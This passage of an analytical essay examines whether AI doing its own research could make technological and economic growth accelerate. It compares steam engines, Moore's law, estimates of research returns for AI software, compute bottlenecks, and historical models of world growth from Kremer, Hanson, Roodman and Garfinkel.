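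The number of skilled people did grow. According to MacLeod and Nuvolari, employment in mechanical engineering rose by 9.4 percent a year between 1841 and 1851, faster than in any other British industry. The field still employed only about 3 percent of manufacturing workers in 1851, although it had produced nearly 30 percent of British patents in the 1840s. Engines helped indirectly by creating work for engineers and making the country richer, but firms had to draw people from other trades and train them. Henry Maudslay's London workshop trained seven of the 44 engineers in MacLeod and Nuvolari's network, more than any other workshop in the study, while Watt's firm trained four.

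### Which of these limits apply to AI

AI also has physical limits, since chips use energy and give off heat, but nobody has an equivalent of Carnot's formula for the least computing a given mental task requires. Steam engineers started within seven doublings of their physical limit, while AI developers don't know how far they are from theirs. This is a reason to think AI progress could continue for longer, but Palmer's mistake is a reason to distrust confident estimates, whether high or low.

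AI differs more clearly from steam engines in the cost of copies. Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can copy it for almost nothing, and a software improvement can reach every machine that runs the model within days. Each running copy still needs chips and electricity, and someone has to build the factories and power stations that supply them. A feedback loop through software alone therefore largely avoids the steam engine's cost problem, but a loop that depends on more hardware does not.

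Like the Cornish engineers, AI developers need to test their ideas. Cornish engines ran day and night, and faults in a new design often appeared only after long use. AI experiments are usually much quicker, but a large training run still takes time and uses scarce chips, and even a faster thinker has to wait for the run to finish to learn the result.

AI differs most from steam in that it can add directly to the supply of skilled work, for example by writing code or planning experiments, which no steam engine or lathe could do. How much this matters depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of research work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace and each part has to wait for the others. Research then goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. If $f$ is 25 percent, research goes only a third faster. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and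 at 99 percent a hundred times.

Claude's 26 percent share of Anthropic's research in August 2026 suggests that people were still a major bottleneck. The formula doesn't apply directly to that share, because leading a piece of work is not the same as doing it instantly. People were an even greater bottleneck for the steam engine, because they did essentially all of the designing from Newcomen's time to the end of the Cornish engine.

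## When research returns are high enough for growth to accelerate

Unlike better steam engines, better AI can do the work of the researchers who improve it. Progress would not necessarily speed up even if AI did all of this work, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more effort. Growth accelerates only if the supply of research rises faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

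Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double AI's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates even though the work has become harder. The dividing line is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which keeps the pace constant.

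### The standard model

Economists use a more general version of this example. Let $A$ be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of an AI program. Let $S$ be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the technology, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

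The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 52 percent, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate that a given team can achieve by 29 percent.

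Research returns are the ratio of the two, $r = \lambda/\beta$. To see what $r$ means, suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate $g_S$. The growth rate of the technology then settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_S = r\, g_S,$$

because only at that rate does the extra effort exactly offset the extra difficulty. So $r$ is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. (Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so either will do.) This makes it possible to estimate $r$ from history, before AI does any of the research.

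Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so $S$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. As the technology improves, the growth rate rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ ($r$ above 1) and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller ($r$ below 1). Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

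### Two worked cases

Let $\lambda$ be 0.6. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last. If $\beta$ is 0.75, then $r$ is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 percent longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| Doublings | Total improvement | Months needed, r = 1.2 | Months needed, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
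| 5 | 32 times | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11.2 | 64 |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 13.1 | 197 |
| No end | infinite | 14.9 | never |

When $r$ is 1.2, the doubling times form a shrinking series that sums to $1/(1-0.933)$, or about 15 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The acceleration is gentle at first, with the eleventh doubling taking half as long as the first. When $r$ is 0.8, progress slows down but still produces a thousandfold improvement in under a year and a half. An $r$ below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration but not a short period of very fast progress.

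$r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.83, $r$ is again 1.2, but infinitely many doublings fit into about nine months instead of 15.

Physical limits would stop growth from accelerating to infinity. A fixed stock of chips can do only so many calculations a second, and any task needs some minimum number of calculations. As a program approaches that minimum, further research barely improves it, so $r$ falls towards zero. If the limit were ten doublings above the starting point, efficiency would improve roughly a thousandfold before the acceleration ended. With a limit thirty doublings away, AI could become about a billion times more efficient in little more than a year.

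Nobody knows where this limit lies, but Forethought argues that it is unlikely to be just above human level, since humans are presumably the first species on Earth able to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. Developers will also probably train the first AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

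### Moore's law

Computer chips are the best-known historical test. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares this growth with the research behind it. The paper adds up the relevant research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers.

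Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. Research productivity, the growth rate per unit of effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18. The 2020 version of the paper gives the same figure.

That fall is weaker evidence against a runaway loop than it looks, because $r$ depends on the ratio of the two growth rates. For chips, $r$ is 35/6.8, or about 5, far above the threshold. Bloom and colleagues express the same result as a $\beta$ of 0.2, with $\lambda$ set to 1.

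With that $\beta$, each doubling of density cuts research productivity by 13 percent, and 21 or 22 doublings cut it by a factor of about 20. But if chips did the research, each doubling would also double the research effort. Twice the effort at 87 percent of the productivity makes growth 74 percent faster. Productivity falls whenever $\beta$ is above zero, so we can't tell from the fall alone whether $r$ is above or below 1.

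Any technology in this model grows steadily if research effort grows steadily, whatever its $r$, so the steadiness of Moore's law doesn't settle the question either. Returns are much lower for corn yields, where Bloom and colleagues estimate a $\beta$ of 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research they count, which makes $r$ about 0.2 or 0.14. Chip density didn't accelerate despite its high $r$ because people did most of the research, and their number depended on budgets and hiring rather than doubling each time chip density did.

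The estimate of $r$ for chips stays high under different measures of research effort. Depending on which spending Bloom and colleagues include, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, which puts $r$ between about 4.6 and 7.3. Help from outside the industry, such as discoveries in materials science, is a harder problem. Bloom and colleagues point out that this help would make research productivity look better, so it can't explain the decline they found. But it would also make $r$ look higher than the industry could achieve by itself.

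### Two readings of Moore's law

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) again argues that the pace of chip progress depends on how fast engineers think. Minds a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubts they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

In his example, engineers run as software on their own chips, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. The example leaves out the growth in research effort behind the historical doublings. With Bloom and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.2 and a $\lambda$ of 1, the doublings take 18 months, then 10.3, then 5.9, and infinitely many fit into 42 months. The correction is small because $r$ is high. Both calculations ignore the time it takes to build factories.

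In 2001, Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep its pace once computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that the work might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at it. That means an $r$ of exactly 1 in the model, which is hard to reconcile with a historical figure of 5.

Chips can improve exponentially even if rising difficulty prevents an explosion, as long as research effort grows exponentially. With an $r$ of 0.5 and research effort growing 10 percent a year, for example, they would improve by 5 percent a year. Yudkowsky therefore overstates his case when he says that any regular rise in difficulty that prevented an explosion would have limited human engineers to slower-than-exponential progress. That would follow only if the number of engineers had stayed the same. His better evidence is that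 computing power doubled in less time than Intel's research investment did, which suggests an $r$ above 1.

The computer scientist Ed Felten argues on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that exponential growth need not bring an explosion. He notes that computing power improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life. He is right, but people designed those chips, so his example doesn't show what would happen if the designers were AI systems running on the chips.

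Felten's second argument is more relevant. The computing power behind chess programs and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially for more than thirty years, but the programs' Elo ratings rose linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, a much more intelligent machine may be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten supposes that intelligence $I$ grows at a rate proportional to $\log I$, so after a time $T$ it has grown roughly in proportion to $T\log T$, which is barely faster than linear growth.

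The Elo scale makes the chess evidence weaker than it looks. Each additional 100 points of lead multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. A developer can also use greater efficiency to run more copies, even if no copy becomes more intelligent. Felten's worry then depends on how much the extra copies add and how fast the work gets harder, which $\lambda$ and $\beta$ already measure. Chess does have a low $r$, which gives him some support.

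### Estimates for AI software

In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress in AI software could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario Forethought calls a *software intelligence explosion*. They measure progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and compare this with growth in the number of researchers, using estimates by the research group Epoch.

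In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's central estimate of $r$ is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, Forethought compares a typical improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of around 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an $r$ of about 4, but Forethought warns that the assumptions behind it are questionable.

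These figures leave out some kinds of progress. Developers can combine better training methods with better ways of using a finished model, and new models can do things that older ones couldn't do at all. Forethought thinks each of these omissions might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and estimates an overall range of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly.

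Both adjustments are largely judgement calls, and either is big enough to determine the answer. The midpoint of the final range is 1 on a log scale. The report concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant.

In its illustrations, the first doubling after AI takes over all the research takes a month. With an $r$ of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in just under a year and continues to slow after that. With an $r$ of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

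A more recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), is closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on the computing power needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. The main evidence is how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates from training and concludes that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so $r$ is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

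| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 5 | 4.6–7.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Game-playing AI, data needed for training | 1.6 | – |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

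(The chip range reflects different ways of counting research, while the other ranges are statistical. The figures for language models are from Tadepalli's list of published estimates.)

### Whether more copies are enough

Tadepalli also criticises the standard model for treating any researcher as replaceable by enough weaker ones. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can't do at all, no matter how many copies are run.

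If AI can do a fraction $f$ of the tasks and there is no limit to how many copies can run, research speeds up by at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{2.56}.$$

The exponent of 2.56 reflects Tadepalli's central assumption that tasks can only partly substitute for one another. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Growth keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do both rise fast enough.

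Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. The central estimate of returns for this part of the loop is 3.45, well above the required threshold of 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

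### Experiments need computing power

The most important objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the stock of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

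How serious this is depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. Let $L$ be the amount of thinking and $K$ the computing power available for experiments. If both matter equally at the start, effective research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

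which becomes $\sqrt{KL}$ when $\sigma$ is 1. The table shows what happens to $F$ when thinking increases and computing power stays the same.

| Amount of thinking | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, more thinking can at most double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how the condition for accelerating growth depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition is still that $r$ exceeds 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the threshold for $r$ is higher, and equals 2 with the equal weights used here. If $\sigma$ is below 1, growth can't keep accelerating unless improvements become easier to find as the technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

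Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period compared with researchers' pay. If laboratories responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest one can easily replace the other. On this basis, they estimate $\sigma$ at 2.58, so the bottleneck would not prevent an explosion.

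Their other version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. This version gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

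The data can't establish which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The later estimate for OpenAI implies about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive.

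Forethought gives several reasons why the bottleneck might be mild. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs in advance, choose better experiments and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

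The first reply works only if researchers can keep their experiments small. If a laboratory also uses its better algorithms to train more capable models, and has to test ideas near that level, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which methods for training language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might therefore run out of good ideas sooner than one would predict from the historical $r$. But this pattern may exist partly because laboratories expected to have more chips and looked for methods that would suit them. With a fixed stock, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

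I think the compute bottleneck is a good reason to prefer Forethought's lower range for $r$ to its higher one. It doesn't justify confidence that an explosion is impossible, which would require strong evidence that $\sigma$ is below 1.

### Training time and the measurement of effort

Training a leading model can take months, which would limit how quickly one generation of AI researchers could produce the next. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold. The next run could take a third as long, about 20 days, and still produce a model equivalent to one trained with ten times as much computing power as the first. If every generation repeated this, all the runs after the first would take a month in total.

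This uses about a third of the doublings in efficiency to save time rather than improve the model, and it works only if runs can keep getting shorter. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, which seems reasonable as long as the other conditions hold.

All the estimates of $r$ measure past research effort poorly. Headcounts leave out computing power, count a newly hired graduate the same as the inventor of a major method, and often include sales and operations staff. Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1, using rough figures of threefold annual growth for both algorithmic efficiency and research effort. They would prefer to measure effort by averaging the growth of researchers, experiments and AI labour, weighted by each one's share of laboratory spending, but laboratories don't publish those shares.

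The estimate of $r$ is very sensitive to its inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise $r$ to 2.1. If research effort had grown fivefold instead of threefold, $r$ would fall to about 0.7. Most of the data also predate the recent growth in AI's contribution to research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work rose 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

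While people still do part of the research, doubling AI's efficiency less than doubles research effort, so $r$ alone doesn't determine whether growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that if $r$ is 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself.

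Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. They base this on the 16 points that Claude models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on a report from Anthropic's staff that an AI model had made them about four times as productive. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled research effort over those 16 points, each point would have added about 4.4 percent. On these numbers the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they believe it has been getting stronger.

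Even this conclusion depends on $r$. If $r$ is 1.9, as estimated for language models, the threshold drops from 15 percent to about 8 percent, and the 9 percent figure is just above it. Laboratories could reduce much of the uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI.

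## World economic growth as a precedent

For most of history, people who produced more food raised more children, and some of those children found better ways to produce food. This feedback loop added to the supply of inventors more directly than steam engines or chips did. If it made world economic growth accelerate for thousands of years, it is a precedent for AI that adds to its own supply of researchers.

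### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer set out a classic version of the argument in 1993. It starts from Thomas Malthus's idea that population grows until the land can feed no more people. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $P$ the population. Suppose that output is $AP^{2/3}$, so that doubling the number of farmers on the same land raises output by only 59 percent. (The exponent is illustrative.) Each person then has less, and population stops growing when output per person, $AP^{-1/3}$, falls to subsistence level. In suitable units, this happens when

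$$P = A^3.$$

The other half of the loop is that more people have more ideas. Anyone can use an idea without using it up, so in the simplest version technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = aP.$$

The first equation implies that population grows three times as fast as technology, so $\dot P/P = 3aP$. The solution is the simple hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

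Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. A 1 percent improvement in farming led to 3 percent more people, so population $P$ rose in proportion to $A^3$, where $A$ is the level of technology. If technology's growth rate is $aPA^{-\beta}$, it is then proportional to $A^{3-\beta}$, which rises as long as $\beta$ is below 3. Research returns $r$ therefore only have to exceed one third. Software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips needs an $r$ above 1, because a 1 percent improvement lets the same chips run only 1 percent more copies.

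David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) gives an example that also includes capital and education. An economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In each generation, people invest enough to raise every input, including technology, by the amount of output. The inputs go from 1 to 2 and then to 6. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output goes from 1 to 4. It then reaches 36, and 1,764 a generation later. If technology stayed at 1, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

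### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson models estimates of world output since two million BC as three long periods of steady growth, or modes, with comparatively short transitions between them.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
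| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson also counts a mode before foraging, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next transition speeds up growth by the same factor as one of these three transitions, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years.

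The date of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. If industry lasts for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would arrive in about 2067 or 2075. Another way of counting the doublings gave 1976 and 1996, but no such mode had appeared by then.

Two transitions in human history and one in animal evolution are very little evidence for a forecast this dramatic. The result also depends on how the modes combine. A version that adds up exponentials fits almost as well, but it gives a doubling time of 15 years for industry and between about two and a half weeks and four years for the next mode. It also requires an extra mode between farming and industry that is hard to interpret.

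Hanson's preferred version has so far predicted growth that is too fast. When two modes are equally large, its growth rate is the average of theirs, which comes to about 5.7 percent a year in 2020, or about twice the current growth rate of world output. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson later restated the forecast more loosely, saying he expects a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

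### Roodman's single curve

Roodman fitted one accelerating curve instead. The model in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is roughly

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks},$$

where $y$ is world output and $\delta$ allows for steady losses such as wear and tear. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential on average, and if it is above zero, growth tends to accelerate towards infinity. Using estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman puts $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the main part of the growth rate by about 46 percent.

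In the median projection, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in $10^{69}$. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will start to matter, not as a literal forecast. He still thinks it points to a real possibility of collapse or of very fast growth, most plausibly through AI.

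The shocks greatly affect timing. When Roodman restarted the model from 10,000 BC, one simulated history took off by 3000 BC, while others had not taken off by AD 5000.

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) also supports the single-curve reading. If output follows a simple hyperbola, one divided by output falls in a straight line over time. A similar transformation straightened the trend in warship size. The paper fits such a line to world output from AD 1000 to 1955 and finds no break at the Industrial Revolution. After about 1955, output grew more slowly than the line implies.

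Dates predicted from such curves have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman's curve has had similar problems. He tested it by fitting it only to the data before each date and then predicting the next figure. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low since 1990. Without the shocks and losses, a curve with a $B$ of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of $1/(0.55 \times \text{years left})$. For 2026 this is about 9 percent a year, three times the actual rate. World output had fallen below the curve well before modern AI arrived.

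### How much the early record can show

Both readings require estimates of what people produced in the distant past. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these estimates are mostly too unreliable to use. Researchers usually infer early output from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence, but the population figures are often guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

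Even if the figures are right, they show little acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel fitted the equation $\dot P/P = aP^b$ to population data starting in 10,000 BC, extending the data one point at a time. The exponent $b$ was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, it became significant earlier, but mainly because of a single data point covering the start of farming. A positive $b$ in data that include the Industrial Revolution doesn't show that growth accelerated continually, because a single lasting rise in growth, such as a hypothetical jump from zero to 2 percent a year in 1700, is enough to produce it.

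Garfinkel leans towards seeing the Industrial Revolution as a one-off change in how economies grow. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology, yet the revolution began in Britain, which is odd if population was the main cause. Much of China's earlier growth seems to have come from new crops, cleared land and better markets, with invention playing a smaller part. Pre-industrial economies also got almost all their energy from plants and animals, which limited how much energy they could use until coal became a major source.

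Research on England gives this view some support. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025) estimate that English productivity did not grow before about 1600. But ideas spread between countries, so a long standstill in one country doesn't show that the worldwide loop was inactive.

In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable. He thought people should therefore mostly rely on what they would have believed without the data. He considered a single noisy curve the simpler starting point, because three separate exponentials have more numbers to adjust. The three exponentials also fit the more reliable data since 1500 poorly. Garfinkel replied that a change lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials while it is under way.

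Christiano also roughly checked whether growth sped up between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible. The population figure for AD 1 could quite possibly be wrong by that much, so the evidence for steady acceleration before 1500 is weak.

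Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to population, even though any $B$ above zero produces hyperbolic growth. He accepted that growth may accelerate in bursts, and that all the bursts may be over.

Garfinkel's criticism removes the reason to expect another acceleration on a particular date, but it doesn't rule one out. He said that if growth has jumped twice in human history, a natural estimate of the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50 percent. Holden Karnofsky used the accelerating curve in his case for the importance of this century, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he still calls the curve "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit".

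### Why acceleration stopped

In the late 19th century, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. The change later spread to most of the world. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

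This broke the first half of Kremer's loop, in which more output led to more people. More people still meant more ideas, and more ideas still raised output. If population grows at a steady rate regardless of output, technology growth settles at $r$ times that rate. With an $r$ of one third and population growth of 1 percent a year, technology improves by a third of a percent a year. If population stops growing, technology growth eventually falls toward zero.

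Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the fertility decline to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the last 150 years, even though world output accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. Total world output stopped accelerating later, because population in poorer countries was still growing quickly in the 1960s. In Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling time for world output shortens to about 15 years by 1975 and then lengthens.

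The simple model implies that growth in income per person should slow when population growth does, but in the United States it stayed at about 1.7 percent a year while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. A likely reason is that a growing share of people went into research, as happened in the chip industry. That share can't rise forever, so this would only postpone the slowdown.

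A commenter on Christiano's essay draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. World growth fell from about 6 percent in 1965 to about 3.5 percent three doublings later, which the commenter considers unprecedented and a weak sign that growth has already peaked. The fertility explanation is compatible with this view, because it gives no reason for growth to recover as long as people do the research.

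### Whether AI would restore the loop

Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that the models that explain steady growth since 1880 also allow faster-than-exponential growth if higher output can again increase the number of researchers. AI that can do people's work would meet this condition, because a richer economy could add researchers by building more chips and running more AI.

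AI workers could also speed up growth without making any discoveries. Let $K$ be the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI. If machines can do every job, doubling them doubles output, so output is $AK$. If owners reinvest a share $s$ of output, the machines increase at a rate

$$\frac{\dot K}{K} = sA.$$

Suppose that a dollar's worth of machines produces 60 cents of output a year after wear and tear, and that owners reinvest half of it. The economy then grows by 30 percent a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and doubles about every 2.6 years. If AI researchers also raise $A$, the growth rate rises. An economy that depends on human workers can't grow this way, because firms can't produce more workers by investing, and a child takes about twenty years to start work.

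In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation. They found most of them unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not justified. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes their report and Davidson's as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It also cites the historian Ian Morris's point that even ordinary growth would be transformative. At 3.5 percent a year, output multiplies about 31-fold in a century.

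Economists mostly project that growth will slow over the long run. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites reviews in which growth continues to fall in most countries. If forecasters assume that people will keep doing most of the work, their projections aren't evidence about what would happen if AI took it over.

### Land, energy and tasks that need people

AI can't make more land or sunlight. In one of Roodman's simulations, natural resources are fixed and have an exponent of 0.1, so multiplying every other input except technology by ten raises output only eightfold. Growth still explodes, because better technology more than makes up for the fixed supply of resources. In another simulation, economic activity uses resources up, and output takes off and then collapses. Roodman warns that people and policies in this model don't respond to the coming shortage, so it shows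 only that an accelerating economy won't necessarily keep accelerating.

Fast enough economic growth could reach even distant physical limits within decades. People use energy at a rate of very roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use rose in step with output, it would reach that level in about 33 years at 30 percent annual growth, compared with about three centuries at today's growth rate. The economy could therefore grow enormously before the supply of sunlight limited it, although shortages of power stations or suitable sites could slow it much sooner.

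Tasks that AI can't do may be a more immediate limit. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that an improvement's effect on total growth depends on the size of the sector it occurs in. Farming and manufacturing have improved greatly, but they now make up such a small share of rich economies that further gains barely raise total growth.

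The same problem could limit growth from AI. Suppose that automated industries account for 20 percent of spending and grow by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. The whole economy then grows by 6.8 percent. If automated products become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 5 percent, growth drops to about 2.5 percent, even though the automated industries still grow by 30 percent. If people instead shift their spending towards what AI can produce, that share rises and the economy grows faster.

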